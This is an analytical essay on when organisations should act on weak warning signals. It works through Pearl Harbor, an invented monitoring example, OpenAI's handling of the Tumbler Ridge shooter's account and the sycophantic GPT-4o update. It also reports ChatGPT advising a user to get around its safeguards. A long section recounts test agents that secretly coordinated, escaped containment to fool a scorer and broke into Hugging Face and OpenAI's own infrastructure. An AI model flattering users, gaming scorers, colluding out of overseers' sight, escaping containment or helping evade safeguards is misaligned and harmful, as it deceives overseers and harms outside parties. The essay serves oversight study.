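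The formula also leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence, which an analyst often has. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, built a model that revisits the choice every twelve hours, and applied it to the ten days before Pearl Harbor. The model tracks the probable position of the Japanese carriers, whose radios had gone silent. Blum and Paté-Cornell put the probability of silence at 80% whether the carriers were in home waters or far out in the Pacific away from any target, so silence could not distinguish between the two. They put it at 20% if the carriers were around Japan's mandated islands, where American analysts expected plenty of radio traffic.

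The model started with a 9.5% chance that Oahu was the carriers' next target and an 85.5% chance that it was Manila Bay. Even on 6 December, the model's estimated chance of an attack on Oahu within a week was only 2.5%. But it recommended an alert for Oahu on 2 December, when the estimated chance of an attack within two days was too small to show on the graph.

The model recommended an alert on 2 December because Blum and Paté-Cornell had assumed that an alert cost one hundred-thousandth as much as a successful surprise attack. With those costs, the simple formula gives a threshold of 0.001%. They say they found no documents from which to estimate the costs and relied on their own sense of history. If an alert had cost one hundredth as much as the attack, the threshold would have been about 1%, and the model would probably not have recommended an alert that day. Their exercise shows that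 an unlikely attack can justify an alert, but it is weak evidence that officials in 1941 should have ordered one on 2 December.

A threshold of 0.001% would probably also have justified alerts in many tense weeks when no attack came. Blum and Paté-Cornell assume that the crisis will arrive eventually, so they write that "No alert is ever truly false in this model, only premature!" Sadtler's forecast was premature in this sense, but the people who must respond to an early alert still lose training, sleep and some of their trust in the next one, and *C_false* should include those losses.

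### A monitor for 100 million users

An AI developer looking for people who plan violence faces the same choice with far more cases and a very low base rate, meaning that a tiny share of the cases are real threats. In an invented example, a developer has 100 million users, of whom 100 are real threats. Its automated monitor catches 99% of the real threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

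| | Users | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Everyone else | 99,999,900 | about 100,000 | about 99,900,000 |

The monitor is very accurate by most standards, but only about one in a thousand of its flags identifies a real threat. Harmless users outnumber threats by a million to one, so even a tiny rate of false alarms produces far more flags than the threats do.

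A person should read every flagged conversation if missing a threat is 10,000 times as bad as reading a harmless one. At that ratio, a conversation is worth reading when its chance of being a real threat exceeds 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. A flag has about a 0.1% chance of being real, ten times the threshold. Reading them all would still be justified if it led to effective action in only half of the real cases.

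Referring a flagged user to the police requires stronger evidence than reading what was flagged, because a mistaken referral can bring officers to the door of someone who was writing a story. Suppose that a miss does 100 times as much harm as a mistaken referral. A referral is then justified only if the chance that the user is dangerous exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. For a flagged user, that chance is about 0.1%. If the developer referred every flag, it would report about 100,000 harmless people to the police along with 99 dangerous ones. The flag alone therefore does not justify a referral, although it easily justifies a reading.

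Reviewers can get the missing evidence by reading the conversations. If they recognise 90% of the real threats and wrongly keep 5% of the harmless conversations, about 89 threats and 5,000 harmless users remain. The chance that a remaining case is real is then about 1.7%, which is above the threshold. But referring them all would still mean 56 mistaken referrals for each real threat. Anyone who finds this unacceptable must think that a missed threat is less than 56 times as bad as a mistaken referral. A company has to judge how much worse a missed threat is, because arithmetic cannot settle it. OpenAI's rule for referring users to the police, which became important in the Tumbler Ridge case, is a threshold of this kind.

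A second reviewer could reduce the mistakes. If the second made errors at the same rates as the first but independently, about 80 threats and 250 harmless users would remain, so nearly one in four of the remaining cases would be a real threat. The developer would miss nine more real threats but avoid 4,750 mistaken referrals, which is worthwhile at the assumed costs. In practice the errors would overlap because both reviewers would be reading the same words, so giving the second one new evidence, such as the account's earlier conversations, would help.

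### Cheap steps deserve low thresholds

The formula gives a separate threshold for each step an organisation could take in response to a warning, and steps that take less effort have lower thresholds. Organisations often treat a warning instead as something to believe or dismiss. In the next table, the harm from a miss is still set at an invented 10,000 readings, and each step is assumed to prevent that harm if the threat is real.

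| Step | Cost of taking it wrongly, in readings | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Read the conversation | 1 | 0.01% |
| Check the account's earlier activity | 5 | 0.05% |
| Suspend the account during review | 20 | 0.2% |
| Refer the user to the police | 100 | 1% |

In this example, a flag justifies reading the conversation and checking the account's history, but not suspending the account. If reading the conversation raises the probability to 0.5%, the developer should suspend the account and keep investigating, even though it does not yet have grounds to call the police.

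A developer can usually set a lower threshold still for misbehaviour by an AI agent, because pausing the agent harms no one. If a mistaken pause wastes $50 of work and an intrusion into another company's network would cost $1 million, the developer should pause the agent whenever the chance of an intrusion exceeds 0.005%.

The officers at Pearl Harbor also had easy steps available. Tyler could have checked on the flight without sounding the air-raid alarm, by telephoning someone who knew when the B-17s were due and how many were coming. Short could have made sure that Kimmel knew about the Mori call.

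The Navy took intermediate steps, sending the call to its linguists and a destroyer to the harbour entrance, but it mistakenly let other precautions wait for the results. An intermediate step needs a deadline, and somebody must decide in advance what happens if no answer comes by then. For example, a developer could automatically suspend a flagged account if nobody has finished checking it within a day.

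### Alert fatigue

People who handle many false alarms may come to pay less attention to each one, a problem known as alert fatigue. In the example, a reviewer who spent five minutes on each flag would read 96 in an eight-hour day and see a real threat about once every two working weeks. Someone who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99.9% of the time, just as Tyler would have been right on any earlier morning to assume that the planes were American.

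Fatigue can make a more sensitive monitor worse. Suppose the developer adjusts its monitor to catch all 100 threats, but it now also flags 1% of harmless users, leaving reviewers with a million flags. If the extra work reduces the share of real threats they recognise from 90% to 60%, they will find 60 threats instead of 89. The developer can test human reviewers for this, as well as AI agents, by slipping old cases into the queue unannounced.

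The company may do better with a slightly less sensitive monitor that raises fewer false alarms. A monitor that caught only 95% of threats but wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless users would produce about 10,000 flags, nearly one in a hundred of them real. Reviewers who recognised 90% of the threats they read would find about 86, three or four fewer than before, and would have 90,000 fewer conversations to read. At the assumed costs, the saved reading is worth more than twice as much as the lost threats. Any improvement in the reviewers' attention would be a further benefit. The company might also find some of the threats the monitor missed, but only if it spent the saved hours looking for them in other ways, such as following up reports from users and staff.

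## When a developer decides that a signal is not enough: Tumbler Ridge and GPT-4o

People can read a signal carefully, discuss it and still decide that it is too weak to act on. OpenAI did this twice in 2025. In April it released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. In June it decided not to tell the police about a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people.

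### What OpenAI has confirmed about Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) revealed that OpenAI staff had discussed her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

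OpenAI's vice-president of global policy gave the company's account in a letter of 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). The table separates what OpenAI has confirmed, in that letter or through a spokeswoman, from what the newspaper learned from unnamed sources.

| | Confirmed by OpenAI | Reported from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| The signal | An automated system flagged the account | She had described scenarios of gun violence over several days |
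| The review | Staff considered whether to ban the account and whether to tell the police | About a dozen employees took part in the debate |
| Disagreement | Not confirmed | Some employees feared real violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police |
| The decision | OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, having found no "credible and imminent planning" | Leaders made the decision |
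| Afterwards | She used a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public | |

The most damaging claim, that employees asked their leaders to call the police and the leaders refused, therefore rests on anonymous sources. It is plausible, since OpenAI says it considered a referral.

In early December 2026, outsiders could not yet judge whether those employees had read the messages correctly, because most of the conversations were still secret. The American magazine Mother Jones has published extracts and reports that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical, and praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises this reporting but does not date the conversations. Some may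 come from her second account, in which case OpenAI's reviewers could not have seen them in June 2025.

### The referral rule and its revision

At the time, OpenAI allowed a referral only if a user's activity showed a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes the same process, in which reviewers could report someone who posed an imminent threat.

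"Credible" and "imminent" are separate conditions. A threat is credible if the person may well mean it and be able to carry it out, and any sensible threshold for action has to consider that. Imminence is harder to defend as a condition for every referral. It makes sense for an emergency call, because officers need a reason to rush to someone's door. But an early warning can be more useful than a late one, because it gives the police more time to talk to the family or find out whether there are guns in the house.

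A strict test of imminence would also exclude most people who plan violence but don't tell a chatbot when they will act. In 1941, the same test would have given commanders in Hawaii no grounds for an alert until the attack began.

OpenAI has since relaxed the rule. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now allow referral even when a user does not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She added that under the new rule OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still requires "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so the main change is in how reviewers interpret those words.

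O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter, so OpenAI may have begun to relax the rule before the shooting. If it did, it already held records of banned accounts that it might have handled differently under the new rule, including Van Rootselaar's. O'Leary did not mention any review of old cases. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that in March Solomon asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to send it to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). A developer that lowers a threshold should review past cases without being asked, at least those that came closest to the old threshold.

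Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. The number would be easier to interpret alongside the total for the same quarter of 2025, the number of accounts reviewers considered and the share of referrals the police found useful. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report for early 2027.

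### The case for a high threshold

OpenAI had serious reasons not to call the police lightly. People tell ChatGPT things they would not tell a friend, including violent thoughts they will never act on. If they expect a frightening message to bring the police, some will stop writing such messages, and a calm reply might have helped some of those people. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, raised a separate concern in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, asking how far private firms "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". A government that can require companies to report violence may later want them to report other things.

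Mistaken police visits do harm too. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the distress unnecessary police involvement can cause individuals and families. Officers who expect a gunman may also frighten or injure someone in a mental health crisis, and a teenager who was writing a horror story may end up in police files. A reviewer who has only the text of a conversation would struggle to foresee these harms.

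The number of cases is also a problem. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one user in a million wrote something equally alarming each week, the company would have 500 such cases a week, or 26,000 a year. Police forces that received them all would soon give each one less attention.

OpenAI sends far more reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house, than it sends to police. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the center in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, compared with little more than two police referrals a day in the third quarter. Software can often recognise an abusive image by matching it to a known file, but it has no comparable way to recognise a violent intention. The main difficulty with referring thousands of violent conversations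 is that most of the referrals would be wrong.

Together these reasons justify a much higher threshold for referring a conversation to the police than for reading it. They are less persuasive when several employees have already read the conversation and some thought it dangerous. By then, monitors and reviewers had discarded nearly all of the harmless material, so referring the remaining cases would not necessarily have overwhelmed the police. But the number of such cases is unknown. If OpenAI's staff had similar arguments over hundreds of accounts a month, the objection about volume would still largely hold.

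### Would a referral have prevented the shooting?

Police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, according to The Wall Street Journal. The newspaper did not report when they removed the guns or whether she used any of them in the attack. A referral might have led only to another police visit, months before the shooting.

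It would still have given them new information, because mental health concerns are often about self-harm, whereas her messages described gun violence. An officer who knew about both her mental health and the messages might have pressed harder to keep guns out of the house, or spoken to the school.

The police had the history of visits and guns, OpenAI had the conversations, and it seems that neither had both. Similarly, on the morning of 7 December 1941, the Navy had the submarine report and the Army had the radar contact. The two signals in Tumbler Ridge were less independent, since the same troubled state of mind may have produced both, so together they would have raised the probability of an attack by less than multiplying their separate effects suggests. But a developer considering a referral should still allow for the chance that the police have evidence it lacks, and so need not be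 convinced by the conversation alone.

Whether a referral is worth making also depends on how likely it is to work. In the earlier invented example, where a missed threat did 100 times as much harm as a mistaken referral, a referral was justified above a probability of about 1%. If the police could prevent only one attack in ten after a referral, that threshold would rise to about 9%.

A referral would probably have improved the odds, but nobody can say by how much. The second account may have been the better opportunity, but OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who came back missed her. New messages about violence from someone the company had already banned and considered reporting would have been much stronger evidence than either account alone. The ban dealt with the breach of OpenAI's rules but did nothing about the danger to people in Tumbler Ridge, and it closed the account where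 reviewers could most easily have watched for signs that the danger was growing.

### The apology, the governments and the courts

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in a letter that the local newspaper, Tumbler RidgeLines, published in April 2026. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not told the police about the account it had banned, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*. A few days later OpenAI published its April explanation of how it handles violent users, which Futurism criticised for not mentioning Tumbler Ridge.

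BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that federal ministers had met OpenAI two days before O'Leary's letter and left disappointed that it had offered no "concrete changes". Sean Fraser, the justice minister, warned that the government would make changes itself if the company did not act quickly. Eby wanted a national standard for when AI companies must alert the authorities. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argued that restricting access to AI products would not settle what companies must do when they detect alarming behaviour, a gap that reporting laws would have to fill.

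Seven families of victims sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California. Staff and students from the school brought 30 more suits in September (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers argued that any case belonged in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). On 21 September, the province and the local school board also sued in California. The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share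 Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

The province's own record may also come under scrutiny. In a July opinion piece for Daily Hive, *Before suing OpenAI, B.C. Government needs to look in the mirror*, the communications professional Anna Lilly argued that the province should first examine its own part in what happened.

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the conversations be released on 8 December, except those about explosives and other weapons, which will stay sealed for now. OpenAI had argued for secrecy by citing the RCMP's continuing investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but according to The Canadian Press, neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for it. Her ruling did not address whether OpenAI had a duty to warn the police. By the time the province sued, no court had applied such a duty to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma,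 2026).

### GPT-4o and the testers' unease

The signal about GPT-4o was much vaguer, and it concerned misbehaviour by the model rather than misuse by a customer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

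The sycophancy came from the model's training. OpenAI refines its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which scoring systems rate the model's responses and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone.

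OpenAI checked its models in several ways before a release. One was an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one.

| Check | What it covered | Result for this update | Why it missed sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None of them tracked sycophancy |
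| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release | The danger came from the model's own manner |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model | Users may enjoy flattery |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some said it "felt" slightly off | Nobody named sycophancy as the problem |

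OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were working on related problems. But the testers were more concerned with the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between favorable measurements and what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the model because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

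OpenAI gave the measurements too much weight. A favourable A/B test is evidence against sycophancy only if a sycophantic model would probably have done worse. Since people often like flattery, such a model might do just as well or better, so the result was good evidence that users liked the model but no evidence that it wasn't sycophantic.

The value of the testers' unease depends on how often they also felt uneasy about models that turned out well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one update in twenty has a serious fault of this kind, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. A report of unease then raises the chance of a fault from 5% to about 17%. That would be too low to justify abandoning the update but would easily justify a week's delay to find out what had bothered the testers. If they felt uneasy about 60% of the sound updates too,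 the chance would stay at 5%. A developer can find out which case is closer to the truth by recording testers' doubts before each release and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night engineers changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday the company started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

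Nobody has established how much harm the model did in those few days. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an outside critique, points to accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. It argues that the update made this much worse but acknowledges that the problem began before it. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025) also treats sycophancy as a continuing problem. It was prompted by later reporting on people whom a chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling".

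The critique called OpenAI's first explanation "paper thin", and the longer account of 2 May reads partly as an answer to such complaints. OpenAI was frank about the testers, but it was reporting on its own decision, and it did not name the people who made that decision or describe what the testers wrote. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to let some volunteers try new models early, and to block a release over bad behaviour even when the A/B results looked good.

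### Judgement, rules and intermediate steps

In both cases, the developer gave more weight to evidence of an established kind than to the judgement of people who had looked closely. The GPT-4o testers could not point to a failed evaluation, and the employees worried about Van Rootselaar apparently could not point to a stated plan with a date.

The employees' warning was much clearer than the testers', if the reporting is accurate. The employees named a danger (real violence) and an action (telling the police), while the testers named neither. But OpenAI had less excuse for overriding the testers' vaguer warning, because a mistaken delay to a software update loses a company some time, while a mistaken police referral can hurt an innocent person.

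When the police are involved, fixed criteria protect users from a nervous or prejudiced reviewer and help different reviewers treat similar cases alike. A company can keep these criteria and still use its staff's judgement by treating serious disagreement among reviewers as a reason to investigate further. For example, if any reviewer believes that a user may kill someone, a rule could require an outside specialist in violent threats to read the case within a day.

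In both cases, the signals reached people with the authority to act, and internal secrecy does not seem to have stopped them. Neither case therefore fits the two failures that the Pearl Harbor inquiries stressed most. The decisions are more like Gerow's refusal to send Hawaii another warning, a decision he had the authority to make. A single named owner for each case might have decided the same way, but could have helped after the ban, when somebody needed to keep looking for Van Rootselaar's return.

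OpenAI had easy options between releasing the GPT-4o update and abandoning it. It could have asked the testers to describe what felt wrong, or had them compare the old and new models' replies to someone making a bad decision. With Van Rootselaar, it did take an intermediate step, the ban, but it had few others in place. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) describes some of the steps OpenAI has added since. The table combines these with the steps that OpenAI's documents and Constantin describe.

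| Step short of calling the police | When OpenAI had it |
|---|---|
| Ban the account | In use in June 2025 |
| Detect new accounts opened by a banned user | In place by February 2026, but missed her second account |
| Alert parents to a teenager's acute distress, if their accounts are linked | From autumn 2025 |
| Consult mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases | By February 2026 |
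| Alert parents after closing a teenager's linked account over violence | From July 2026 |
| End a chat fixated on violence, and pause the account after several | Announced in October 2026 |

Most of these came too late for the decision of June 2025, though OpenAI could have phoned an outside expert that month. The newer steps also share a weakness with the ban. A user whose chats keep ending, or whose account is on hold, can open another account or switch to another company's chatbot, where reviewers don't know about the earlier messages. When a developer bans someone its own staff consider dangerous, it should keep the case open and set a date for a named person to review it.

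## The signals before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

Several signals before the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face did not reach people who could act on them, unlike those in the Tumbler Ridge and GPT-4o cases. From late May to early July, OpenAI staff came across evidence that AI agents were communicating without permission and getting out of their test environment. Yet the company did not realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended.

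### Two accounts of the attack

Most of what outsiders know about the staff's decisions comes from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. It gives the time of many events to the minute but does not name the people who made the decisions.

An outside assessment, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared the same day. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not intended to exist. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

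The assessment is strong evidence about the agents, because OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of their work, including their written reasoning, and did not pay the investigators. It is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's staff. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. It did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also redact the text, though the investigators say it removed nothing important except where they note it. They had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of it.

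### The test and the agents

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test without many of its usual safeguards, to measure the most its models could do, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. One of the two models behind the agents was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers with more safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that only a few employees used and OpenAI never meant to release.

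Some of the test's tasks may be impossible. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. Each was supposed to work alone, but they found they could leave messages for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks they discussed on this message board. The agents pooled what they learned, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents mainly hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Nobody had told them to do any of this, so it was misbehaviour rather than misuse.

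### What staff knew, and when

The table follows OpenAI's technical report, with times in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents | Apparently nothing |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this date, a team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | Traced a security alert to a test run; on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
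| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found a serious compromise and took the service offline |
| 7 July | Started new test runs | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Apparently nothing |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nothing |
| 17 July | | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its announced security incident affected OpenAI's data |
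| 19 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | Received an alert at 12:03 and began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | Connected its models to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |

A signal can fail to produce action in several ways. Staff may not recognise what it means, or they may recognise it but not escalate it. Someone with the authority to act may decide not to, or nobody may be sure who has that authority. Staff may also act but fail to check afterwards that the danger has passed.

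### Late May: a team sees the messages

OpenAI has not named the team that saw the messages in late May or explained what the team made of them. But on 5 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the message board existed. This was a failure to escalate the messages, and perhaps also to recognize what they meant. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident. The post says some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report says only that they "could have".

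Divided responsibility is a plausible explanation. OpenAI acknowledges that this kind of behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that it can take several specialist teams to handle. A researcher might regard an agent's note to another agent as an oddity in an experiment, while a security engineer who heard about it might regard it as a breach.

There is little sign that secrecy kept the team quiet. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that until their dismissal staff could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They were protesting against a change in that culture, so they had a reason to praise the earlier one. But two of them had worked on the investigation of the attack and were well placed to know whether a secrecy rule had been the problem.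 Secrecy about the research model is harder to rule out, because few employees used the model and the technical report does not cover how much the security staff knew about its abilities.

Familiarity with earlier escapes may matter as much as either explanation. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, which summarises reporting by other news organisations, quotes an unnamed OpenAI employee as saying that models had broken out of their test environments before, "and we always try to patch them". A U.S. senator's letter to Sam Altman (Blumenthal, 2026) quotes a staff member as saying that related incidents had "been happening for a while". False alarms can make people less attentive, and true alarms that lead to no visible harm may do the same. After several escapes that ended with a patch, staff may have seen the next one as a routine repair. OpenAI told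 Reuters that the early press reports contained "several inaccuracies" but did not give examples.

Blumenthal also mentions a possible signal that OpenAI's technical report leaves out. Outside researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew about the posts by June and cut off the agents' access. If they are right, someone at the company recognised a problem but dealt with only one of the places where agents were talking.

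Missing the May signal may also have worsened the research model's behaviour. OpenAI trained it while agents had the message board and unauthorised internet access. As with GPT-4o, training strengthened whatever behaviour earned a good score, including cheating. In one training run that contributed to the model, serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply as training went on. An earlier response might have kept the model from learning some of this behaviour. Pearl Harbor differs in this respect, because American inaction did not make the Japanese forces more capable.

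### 27 June: the test need not stop

The alert of 27 June was more specific. OpenAI's security monitoring detected suspicious activity inside the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. They found the agents using the shared service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that the run did not have to stop.

The responders had recognised most of the facts but did not see the danger. Signs of hacking are easy to explain away when the test is about hacking, much as Lieutenant Tyler could attribute a radar contact to the bombers he was expecting. But that explanation did not fit the message board well, because the agents were supposed to be working alone.

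It is unclear who had the authority to stop the run. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who can pause or end a test during such an incident, which suggests that staff were unsure in June. If the on-call staff could have stopped it themselves, they made a bad judgement despite having the main facts, and neither divided responsibility nor secrecy explains it. If they could only advise, responsibility was divided between the people who assessed the danger and the people who ran the test. Either way, a pause would have caused little disruption, since no customer was using these agents.

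Responders identified the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the people in charge of incident response did not know about it. A gap between research and security teams cannot fully explain this, because the people handling security alerts already had the information. Similarly, several people within the War Department handled Short's telegram, but nobody acted on what it implied.

OpenAI's records contained more evidence. At the investigators' request, the company gave them the transcript of the agent it believed was the first to gain administrator access, on 26 June. In its reasoning, the agent noted that other agents were running a bulletin board and trying to help one another. Anyone who read the transcript the next day would have seen that the agents were cooperating across separate tasks.

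### 5 to 7 July: the repair and the restart

The agents used the shared service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator control and created an unauthorised account they could use to return. Responders took the service offline that day, revoked the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt version online within hours. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software.

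In a letter to Altman, Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had let its evaluations continue after both the June and July alerts. His complaint is fair for June but incomplete for July. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had paused some evaluations while it investigated and made repairs. It approved restarting them on 7 July, two days after finding the compromise.

The main failure in those two days was that responders treated the event as a software flaw and repaired it, without recognising that the agents' behaviour was a separate problem. The leaders did not know that agents with unrelated tasks had been working together, so they had no reason to ask whether the agents would try again. OpenAI had preserved the old service's storage, which probably contained the messages. The rebuild cleared the message board from the live service only as a side effect.

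OpenAI's follow-up also failed. Its researchers launched tens of thousands of agents over the following days, when they could have restarted with a few and watched whether they tried to get out. The earliest agents in the investigators' data started at about 21:00 on 7 July. Some agents were back on the internet about three hours later, and by the following afternoon they had a new message board.

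Divided responsibility seems to be the best of the explanations for this episode. One group repaired the service and another ran the tests, and apparently nobody had to decide whether the repaired service could safely hold these agents. Kimmel and Short left a similar question open in Hawaii, where each looked after his own part of the defence. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart. Secrecy does not seem to have contributed, since people inside the company had already seen the message board twice and its leaders were entitled to know about it.

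### The attack and its discovery

The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July. Over the next two days they ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. During this time OpenAI's staff apparently had no warning to recognise or escalate. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's monitoring did not alert even the researchers running the test. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI did not monitor such tests by default, and the tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

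The agents could in principle have raised the alarm themselves. OpenAI quotes some that called the activity "clearly unethical" and refused to take part, but Casar writes that none of them alerted a human. It is unclear whether they had an easy way to do so. If they did not, a developer could give agents a channel for reporting other agents' behavior and test whether they use it.

OpenAI's detection systems did not end the attack. Many of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because some outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

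Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, worried about its own data. An employee who knew what agents had done in May, June and early July might also have asked whether OpenAI's agents were responsible. This failure of recognition was more excusable than the earlier ones, because many other organisations run AI agents and criminals can use them too.

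The two companies also held different parts of the evidence. OpenAI had the records of its agents, while Hugging Face found the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers during its investigation. The technical report does not say when it found this. Secrecy was at most a small part of the problem, since Hugging Face had announced the intrusion within three days of stopping it.

OpenAI discovered its role because the agents also attacked its own systems. The 19 July alert was about unusual activity involving the shared service, and nobody connected it with Hugging Face at first. Responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests, and in that time the agents gained control of more of the research infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring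 tool.

On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day. If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone, the company might not have learned what they had done until Hugging Face traced the attack back to it.

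### Two employees' warnings and the pressure to release

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees warned top executives about how the company tested its models. The New York Times reported this on 29 September, in an article that Business Standard ran in India as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). In emails that the Times saw, the employees said they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

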